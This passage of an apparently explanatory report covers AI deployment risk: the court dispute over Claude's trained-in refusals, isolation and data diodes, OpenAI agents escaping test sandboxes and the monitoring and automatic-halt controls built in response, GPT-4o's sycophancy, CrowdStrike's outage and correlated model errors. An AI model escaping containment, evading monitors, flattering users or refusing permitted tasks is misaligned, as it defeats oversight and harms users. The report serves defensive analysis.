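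The department answered that Anthropic exercises its power earlier, when it trains the model. The appeals court agreed on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions trained into Claude had already kept it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas found it reasonable for the department to worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

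These accounts conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. Anthropic is very probably right that it can't reach a copy on a classified network, since such networks are built to prevent outside access, and the government did little to contest the technical description in California. The department is right that a model arrives with whatever behaviour its maker has trained into it. An air gap prevents the maker from controlling a running copy, but it doesn't limit what the maker trains into the model before delivery or puts into the next version.

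Testing before deployment, which Anthropic offered as reassurance, has some value. If Claude carries out 3,000 representative requests without refusing one, the department can be about 95 percent confident that it refuses fewer than one in a thousand. But the operations that worry the department most are rare and unlike one another, so realistic requests are hard to write. Testers would be much more likely to find a refusal that occurs every day than one that occurs only in the first hour of a war. The department could reduce the danger further by keeping a version it has tested instead of taking each update, or by keeping another company's model ready.

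The courts disagreed about whether any of this makes a company a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote of the government's justification that "the record is slim." The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin found that a company openly enforcing its contract is not one. The D.C. Circuit applied a different law, which covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive.

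Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its product. Her objection seems strong, because every maker shapes its model's behaviour through training. If that is manipulation, probably every language model meets the definition, although the department would still have to show a risk to national security.

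The Pentagon could still physically remove Claude. In March, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days. In June, Anthropic needed only hours to switch off its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Pentagon was allowing time to find replacements, but it gives an idea of how different a withdrawal is when the copies are on someone else's network.

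### One-way data flow in power stations and waterworks

Industrial plants keep their control systems apart from other networks mainly to stop outsiders from sending commands, whereas intelligence agencies are mainly concerned with leaks. At a dam, for example, a stranger who can open the gates is far more dangerous than one who knows the water level.

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies recommend that plants push the data an AI system needs out of the control network, without giving the system a standing connection back in. If the data must go on to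 business networks, they advise sending it one way, through a holding area where staff can audit it.

A plant can use hardware to ensure that data only flows out. In a device called a data diode, an optical fibre has only a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. Data can't flow back, whatever the software at either end does. Even if an AI system on the receiving side malfunctions badly, it can't send commands to the plant's valves through the diode.

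Suppose a waterworks wants to know which pumps will soon fail. Sensors on the pumps measure vibration and temperature, the diode passes the readings to the office network, and a model there predicts failures. An engineer reads the predictions and decides whether to send a mechanic. The model's mistakes can still affect the pumps, but only through the engineer's decisions and no faster than she makes them.

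An operator may get tired of checking a model's alarms. If a plant has 1,000 pumps and two are about to fail, a model that catches both but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others will raise about 22 alarms, of which two are real. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and lead to further human error, and they want owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults before relying on a system.

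Engineers commonly divide a plant's computers into levels, from the sensors and motors at level 0 up to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to the guidance, small predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly using data exported from the lower levels. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Where an AI system does adjust equipment, they want a person involved and a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Staff also need to practise working without the AI so that they don't lose the skill.

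Some manufacturers now sell industrial devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. The agencies tell buyers to ask whether a product can run on the premises without constant access to the manufacturer's cloud, and to insist on being able to turn the AI features off. An operator who forgets to ask could buy a new pump controller that connects a previously isolated network to the internet.

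One-way flow rules out some uses of AI in the plant. For example, a model that can't send commands can't adjust the pumps' speed every second to save electricity. The exported data also needs protection, since an attacker who steals a detailed record of how the plant runs can use it to plan a more precise attack.

### When isolation works

Isolation protects a secret archive, a waterworks or a laboratory if the owner knows and has tested every path across the boundary, the task needs nothing from outside, someone checks whatever does cross, and the system stops automatically when something goes wrong.

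Several laboratories found in 2026 that supposedly closed test environments had a way out. Owners should therefore test any claim that a network has no internet access. They should look for connections that appear on no plan, such as a supplier's maintenance link, and then try to reach the outside from within the network. They should repeat these checks because connections, like permissions, accumulate over time. A network with no cable to the outside has an advantage over one that blocks its links through software settings, because a mistaken change to the settings can't reconnect it.

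An isolated model is well suited to summarising documents already on its network, but not to investigating a cyberattack that began this morning, because most of the useful information is outside the network. A robotaxi that needs a remote worker's help at a dark junction can't be isolated. People who need something from outside to do their jobs will find a way to bring it in, so it is usually better to give them a guarded way to do it than to forbid it and have them carry memory sticks.

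Around 2009, the Stuxnet worm, a type of malicious software, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet link, so the worm probably got in on memory sticks. A careful owner of a disconnected network would scan every incoming file and check a new model's digital signature to confirm that it comes from its maker.

However, a signature proves only who sent the file, so the owner also has to run the new version on a separate test system first and keep the old version ready. Outgoing files need a check too, and a person may do this better than a program if there are few enough files to read.

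An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 showed the need for automatic stopping. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* describes an agent that reached the public internet during training in a supposedly closed environment. It sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for more than two hours until someone stopped it by hand.

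After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI required staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September they apparently took at least two hours. An agent that acts every five seconds can take 1,440 actions in that time. This agent did only trivial things, but OpenAI had no way of ensuring that. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the model involved.

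OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company currently trains its most capable models without live internet access, behind several barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates the work from the real computer underneath, and an outer perimeter cuts the cluster of machines off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get out or to contact agents they should not be able to reach. This is a much better test than a checklist, but it misses any way out that those models cannot find.

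OpenAI has also changed how it stops a run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them. A control system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of the most capable research models also stops.

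The last of these rules is the most valuable, because a broken alarm now halts the work instead of letting it continue unwatched. The 35 seconds are less reassuring than they sound, because the count starts only when a person or system gives the instruction. The September run continued for two hours because neither gave it. OpenAI does not claim that its barriers are impossible to breach, and says it should not rely on sandboxing alone. All of this is the company's own description, and outsiders have reason to want more than that. California sued OpenAI that same month over what the state counts as at least 80 escapes from test environments.

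In August OpenAI estimated that one safeguard, monitoring, added 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, and much work was still waiting for secure environments.

Stopping automatically is an easy rule for a training run, because the company loses only time and money, but it is dangerous for a waterworks during a flood or for the defence system that worried Judge Katsas. In such cases the AI has to hand over to something that keeps working, such as the conventional automation that the joint guidance calls for, or a crew that has practised working without the AI. The owner of an isolated copy has to build and rehearse that handover, since nobody outside can step in.

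OpenAI relies most on isolation early on, when it knows least about how a model behaves. After a safety review, employees can use the model while it has access to the internet and company systems. The model may then encounter situations that were not included in tests in a closed environment. OpenAI examines the alerts from this internal use before releasing the model to the public.

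## Updates sent to every user at once: GPT-4o in 2025 and CrowdStrike in 2024

A company that sends an update to all its users at once exposes them all to any new fault in it. In a staged rollout, the company gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens the release only if it works well. In April 2025 OpenAI ran a small trial of a ChatGPT update, misread the result, and released a model that flattered people. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a file to its customers without trying it on a few of them first, and millions of computers crashed.

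### The flattering version of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how such an update works. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

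The updated model praised people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users |
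| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The update had good numbers, and the company chose to launch it even though a few testers were uneasy. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

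The decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Testers often feel that a new version is a bit different, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But the user trial's good result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on what users liked, then took their approval as a sign that it was good, even though a model that flatters people will do well on such a test.

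OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. The company monitored the model for two days and by Sunday concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid destabilising the service. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were to follow later on 29 April (The Decoder, 2025), about five days after the rollout began.

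OpenAI then changed its release process. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a launch even if the model's metrics are good. The company promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early in an "alpha" phase. It also said it would announce even small updates, since it had released this one with little explanation. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first account lacking in detail, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

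### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike's Falcon product monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early when the computer starts. Loading early helps it catch malicious software that also starts early, but an error in the kernel can crash the computer.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new versions of its Falcon software in stages. Its own staff got a new version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the small detection files that tell the software what to look for. Falcon also contains AI models, but the file that caused the crashes held ordinary matching rules, so this was not an AI failure. Any software that a maker updates remotely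 could fail the same way.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to a version of Falcon released in February 2024, which introduced a type of rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the test files and the first four rules that CrowdStrike released accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked up the missing one. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in that field. A program that checks files before release had approved the rule because the program was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Falcon then tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

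CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included many that ran critical services. United Airlines was still warning of delays the next day.

To repair a computer, someone had to start it in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this on every machine unless they could automate it. At 15 minutes per repair, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of the usual number of Windows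 machines were back online by 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the 29 July figure was within the normal range and recovery took roughly ten days.

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also adopted staged rollout for detection files, which now go to a small group first and then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can choose when and where they receive new files.

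A staged rollout would almost certainly have caught this fault, because machines crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs, which happens all the time. If CrowdStrike had started with one in a thousand of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company would have had to watch for machines that stopped responding, though, because a crashed computer can't report its own crash.

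Staging delays protection. CrowdStrike sends detection files separately from its software because attackers change their methods quickly. With three waiting periods of two hours, the last customers get a new file six hours late, which could be too long during an attack. But the July file was meant to collect information about possible new techniques, so a six-hour delay would have done very little harm. Even an urgent file could run on a small group of machines for 15 minutes before going to everyone else.

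### Withdrawing an update and undoing its damage

CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes and OpenAI needed about five days, yet CrowdStrike's customers took longer to recover than ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT's model runs on OpenAI's computers, so once OpenAI had restored the previous version, every user had it again without doing anything. CrowdStrike's file was on its customers' machines, and the crash disabled the software that would have fetched a correction.

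Software on a customer's device is sometimes easier to correct than this. Waymo could update its cars remotely because the fault that made them misjudge school buses didn't stop them from downloading new software. Makers can prepare for faults that stop a device from starting by having it keep the last working version of its software and return to that version automatically after several failed attempts.

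Reversing an update centrally doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. Someone who quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT praised the idea did not get the job back when OpenAI reversed the update on Tuesday. OpenAI also spent much of the five days detecting the problem. The airline computer crashes were obvious, but OpenAI had to work out from user feedback and internal data whether its model had become too agreeable. Even a company that can restore an old version in a day therefore needs a way to detect quickly that an update is faulty.

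### How much a trial can reveal

If a fault appears in a share p of sessions, and sessions are independent of one another, the chance that it appears at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 sessions has about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 10,000 sessions, and about a 95 percent chance in a trial of 30,000. In general, a trial has about a 95 percent chance of showing a fault if it runs for three times the average number of sessions between occurrences.

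A trial of 30,000 sessions is tiny for a large service. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had just one session a week, the trial would cover 0.006 percent of a week's use. After a full release, the same fault would affect 50,000 sessions a week.

However, the formula gives only the chance that a fault appears in the trial, and reviewers still have to recognise it. The trial's 30,000 sessions would contain about three examples. If reviewers recognise only one example in a hundred, because they read few conversations or don't know what to look for, the trial needs three million sessions for a 95 percent chance that they recognise at least one.

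If a company counts complaints instead of reading conversations, it may need a very large number of sessions to detect a small increase. Suppose users already complain in one session in 1,000, and a new fault adds one complaint per 10,000 sessions. In 30,000 sessions, the company expects 30 complaints without the fault and 33 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In about 400,000 sessions, it expects 40 extra complaints on top of the usual 400, which is twice the usual random variation of about 20.

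The GPT-4o trial failed even though it was large enough to reveal the flattery. Flattery was common in the updated model's answers, so even a few hundred conversations must have contained plenty of it. A larger trial would mostly have produced more thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI needed somebody to ask whether the answers were good for users, as some of its testers had more or less begun to do.

The people in a trial also have to resemble the rest of the users. If no one in the trial asks medical questions in Portuguese, it will miss a fault that appears only in those conversations. Thirty thousand sessions from 300 people are much weaker evidence than the same number from 30,000 people, because one person's questions tend to be similar. OpenAI's alpha testers are not representative, because they are volunteers who enjoy testing new models. They are probably more experienced and more sceptical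 than someone who turns to ChatGPT in a crisis, and a flattering model is more dangerous to the person in crisis.

Harms that develop slowly are even harder to detect. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If people take six months to become dependent on a chatbot, a two-week trial won't show it. OpenAI could keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for those six months and compare them with everyone else. This would reveal the harm, but only after most users had been exposed to it.

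Some faults appear only under conditions that never occur in the trial. The flawed February version of Falcon passed through CrowdStrike's staged rollout and then ran for nearly five months without causing this crash, because no detection file used the 21st field. Trying it on more machines or for more months would not have exposed the fault, since the chance of a crash was zero with the old files and close to one with the new file. A system may therefore need a new trial when the files, tools or instructions it uses change, even if the system itself has not changed.

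### Shared faults and spare copies

An owner who can't rule out faults may want a second system that takes over, or raises an alarm, when the first one fails. How much this helps depends on how many faults the two have in common. Take two systems that each fail on 1 percent of tasks:

| Relation between the two systems | Both fail on the same task |
|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 0.01% |
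| A tenth of their faults in common | about 0.11% |
| Identical copies that respond identically | 1% |

In the middle row, the shared faults cause both systems to fail on 0.1 percent of tasks. Each system also fails separately on 0.9 percent, and these failures coincide on 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008 percent. Both systems therefore fail together on about 0.108 percent of tasks, nearly eleven times the rate for independent systems. A third system with the same shared faults would lower the total only to about 0.1 percent, and a hundred more would not bring it below that.

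Identical copies of a system help when one breaks down or loses power, but not when they all have the same fault. In the CrowdStrike outage, a firm with 10,000 Windows machines that all received the faulty file had no more protection than a firm with one. The outage affected only Windows, so firms that also had Mac or Linux computers running CrowdStrike's software could still use those.

### Whether different language models are different enough

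In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models fail independently, as an owner who uses several from different companies might expect. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

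When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On Helm, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

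Random choice is a generous baseline, because wrong answers in a multiple-choice test are often meant to be tempting, and two students who have never met will often choose the same one. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions. This makes little difference to an owner who wants a second opinion, because two models that choose the same tempting answer are still both wrong.

Kim and colleagues also found that shared errors distort tests in which one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. A developer that uses an older model to check a new one before release could miss faults that the two share.

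They then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model and interview the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent, so using different models evidently did not give applicants 20 independent chances. Not all of this is error, since even perfect rankings would agree about unsuitable applicants.

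Newer models still tend to err on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The models were right 92 percent of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models err on exactly the same cases.

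The effect of a correlation ρ on two systems that each fail with probability p is easy to work out. Both fail with probability

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two models are each wrong in 8 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64 percent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong in about 4.8 percent. Hossain and colleagues calculate that the three models together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3 percent of the time, barely better than one model. In 300 comparisons about safety, the vote was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than the average model.

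A second system has to be accurate as well as different from the first, and it is much easier to find one that is only different. Leading models and small open-weight models had much less in common, with an average correlation of 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the accuracy of the vote from 90 to 91.5 percent, still below the 93.3 percent of the three best models alone.

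Other studies from 2026 disagree about the size of the problem, partly because they test models on different tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick that answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

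Buying models from different companies is thus a poor guarantee that their errors will be independent, but some pairs share fewer errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which pairs these are in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts have in common, then compared the models' errors on ten other tests, correcting for tempting wrong answers. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least structure in common shared about half as much failure as the pairs with the most. The relationship was fairly weak for any single pair, so an owner could use it to draw up a shortlist but would still need to test the models.

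Such a test has to use the owner's tasks. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement. Pairing a hesitant model with a decisive one helped more, though the experiment tested only six arrangements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the error correlation again whenever a model is updated, because the update can change which errors that model shares with the others.

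### Voting among programs

Using several models works better for writing computer programs, because an owner can run each program on many inputs and compare the results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and let the resulting programs vote. With five programs per problem, reliability rose from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30 percent. The choice of model made much more difference than the programming language or the wording of the request.

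In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The agents wrote 48 programs that passed an entry test, and each program then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, which can be larger than the circle the task called for, the smallest one that contains them.

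Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful. But more than half of the average for single programs comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound programs can outvote it. Voting did much less about the common mistake. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, while 95 percent of single programs failed on no more than 429. More than half of the single programs never failed, so an owner able to do this much testing might simply choose one of those.

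Using more than one supplier protects better against a bad update than against mistakes the models share. OpenAI's April update did not change Google's or Anthropic's models, and a business that had tested a second supplier in advance could have switched that weekend. Similar mistakes in law or geometry matter little when the danger is a bad update, as long as the suppliers don't release the same new fault on the same day.

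### Whether a flaw in a model can be patched

CrowdStrike found the exact error, corrected a number, added a check, and said the same crash was now "incapable of recurring". Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued in *Securing AI* that makers of machine-learning systems can rarely fix a flaw this way, because a trained model seldom has a single wrong line to correct. In a competition to protect an image classifier against doctored pictures, the winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent. Attackers could still fool it more than half the time. Protecting against one attack can also make another easier. For example, a defence against hiding a tank in an image may help an attacker make a tank appear where there is none.

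Cost was another obstacle. OpenAI knew of a bug that affected GPT-3 but decided that retraining the model was not worth an estimated $4.6 million. Lohn and Hoffman therefore expected fixes to be slow and imperfect, and thought users would have to take more responsibility for protecting themselves.

The argument about cost has become weaker. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each by further training an existing model, which is far cheaper than training a new one from scratch. A maker that hosts its model can also deliver a fix to everyone, so users depend less on their own security teams than Lohn and Hoffman expected.

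Their main point still seems right, especially about attacks. Nobody has a robust defence against prompt injection, and the classifier Anthropic used to block the Amazon technique in June 2026 also blocked harmless requests more often, a drawback of the kind they described. Even in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could name the changes that had probably combined to cause the flattery, but it solved the immediate problem by going back to the older model instead of repairing the faulty one.

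Rolling back an update fixes a flaw only if the update introduced it. Every version of a language model is open to prompt injection, for example, so no earlier version is safe from it. Rolling back also removes whatever the update improved, which is a small loss if the update changed the model's tone but a serious one if it closed a security hole.

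## Dispersing the hardware: data centres hit in the Gulf in 2026

Keeping copies of a system in several buildings helps protect it against fires, floods and bombs, but not against a bad update, which can reach every copy wherever it runs. Military planners have studied dispersal for decades because an enemy most wants to destroy their most valuable equipment.

### How to keep bombers from being destroyed on the ground

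In the early 1950s the US Air Force planned to fight a war against the Soviet Union largely from overseas bases near its targets. Soviet bombers could reach those bases too. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) examined where to base US bombers from 1956 to 1961. They worked at RAND, a research institute the Air Force sponsored. They considered how costs and bomber losses, including losses on the ground, depended on each base's distance from its targets, its supplies and the places from which it might be attacked.

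There was a strong case for bases near the enemy, because a force there could strike more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered a force that could fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period from overseas as from the United States. If nothing else mattered, the overseas force would keep its advantage until the enemy destroyed about 60 percent of it on the ground (2.5 × 0.4 = 1), which a surprise atomic attack might well do on the first morning.

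The 1954 study recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only to refuel them. A bomber that lands for a few hours is much harder to catch on the ground than one that is stationed at the base with its crews, workshops and spare parts. Refuelling every bomber in the air would have removed the need for overseas bases, but it required a very expensive fleet of tankers.

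The Air Force could also spread its bombers over more bases, so the enemy would need more bombs, or harden the bases with shelters, so each bomb would do less damage. Both options cost money that could have bought more bombers. The study compared whole systems by their cost and by how many bombers would survive to carry out their mission, rather than judging the safety of each base alone.

Some protection also depends on warning. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) expected the defences planned for the 1950s to be "entirely ineffective" against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning. If crews hear of an attack in time, they can fly their bombers away, whereas a data centre's owner can send the data elsewhere but can't move the building.

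The sociologist Charles Perrow applied similar thinking to civilian life in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007). He expected organisations to keep failing, including those that prevent and respond to disasters, so he wanted smaller targets: fewer people on coasts that flood, smaller stocks of toxic chemicals near cities, and a smaller share of critical infrastructure in the hands of a few companies. Smaller targets limit the damage from storms, accidents and terrorist attacks alike, so nobody has to predict which will come. But people usually concentrate things because it is cheaper or more convenient, and they would lose some of those benefits under Perrow's remedy.

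### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents computers and storage to other organisations. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones" with separate buildings. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of one another. A customer who uses several zones should be able to keep working if one burns down.

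In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power, including the generators. AWS reported that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected, but warned that demand in the other two zones had risen, so customers might have to wait for new machines or accept a different type.

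The next morning a second UAE zone lost power, and so did a zone in Bahrain after a drone came down near a building there. With two of its three UAE zones down, AWS could not start new machines anywhere in that region. Its main storage service, designed to survive the loss of one zone, began to fail on many requests. The disrupted services in both countries included Bedrock, which customers use to access language models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and run their own models.

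AWS restored some functions by changing its software. By 3 March customers in the UAE could store new files and read them back, but full access to older files had to wait for repairs to the buildings. The expected repair time kept growing. AWS at first spoke of several hours, then of at least a day, and on 30 April of several months. By then the whole Bahrain region was unavailable, because AWS had lost a second zone there in April. AWS blamed the war for the damage, but its public notices do not describe what happened to the second zone. On 15 September it announced that some of the data was beyond recovery:

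| Where a customer kept its data | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only in the first UAE zone hit | AWS cannot restore it |
| In the other UAE zones, or spread across the region | AWS is still working to recover what is inaccessible |
| Only in Bahrain, even across several zones | AWS cannot restore it |
| In a region elsewhere as well | The other copy is safe |

Spreading work over several zones of one region was therefore enough for about 17 hours in the UAE and for at least four weeks in Bahrain. The delay in Bahrain gave most customers time to move before the second zone failed, as AWS had begun telling them to do as soon as it lost the first. After that failure, the database company MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on AWS, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that it could no longer move, back up or restore the databases in Bahrain.

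The harm the outages did to the public is harder to establish. Several large UAE banks had trouble with their apps and phone lines in early March, but The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) could not establish whether the damage at AWS was responsible. In Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a person familiar with the situation said the damage did affect some banking. AP found the disruption local and limited, unlike earlier AWS outages in which faulty software interrupted services around the world.

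Most of the details come from AWS, which has an interest in presenting the damage as exceptional. It wrote that the losses in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand." That describes the design accurately, but AWS chose it, and planning for the loss of only one zone at a time suits the risk of fire much better than the risk of war.

### What extra copies save

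Suppose a company has four sites, each with a quarter of its computers and a full copy of a model's weights. Over some period, each site has a 10 percent chance of destruction. If the sites are independent, the chance of losing every copy of the weights is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 percent.

On average, though, the company still loses 10 percent of its computers, as it would if they were all at one site. It suffers losses more often, because the chance of losing at least one of the four sites is about 34 percent, but most of these losses are small. If the company loses a quarter of its computers, it can postpone its less urgent work, whereas it would have to stop if it lost them all.

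Dispersal also makes spare capacity cheaper. A company with one site needs a second of the same size to keep running at full capacity if it loses the first. If it spreads the same work evenly over five smaller sites, it needs only one extra site of that smaller size, provided that it never loses two at once. AWS's customers had trouble finding spare machines on the first day. AI chips are scarcer than ordinary computers, so replacements for them will probably be even harder to rent.

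Backing up a model's weights hardly requires a second data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. The owner could send it to another continent in less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. One copy in a distant vault protects the weights better than four copies in the same country, though every copy adds to the risk of theft.

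Data that keep changing are harder to protect than model weights. The weights stay the same after training, so a month-old backup is still current. A bank's records change every second, and a bank that backs them up nightly can lose a day of them. The records may also take up much more space than a model. A petabyte, 500 times the size of the model above, would take more than nine days to copy over the same connection, so a bank with that much data in the UAE could not have moved it in the 17 hours between the first and second strikes.

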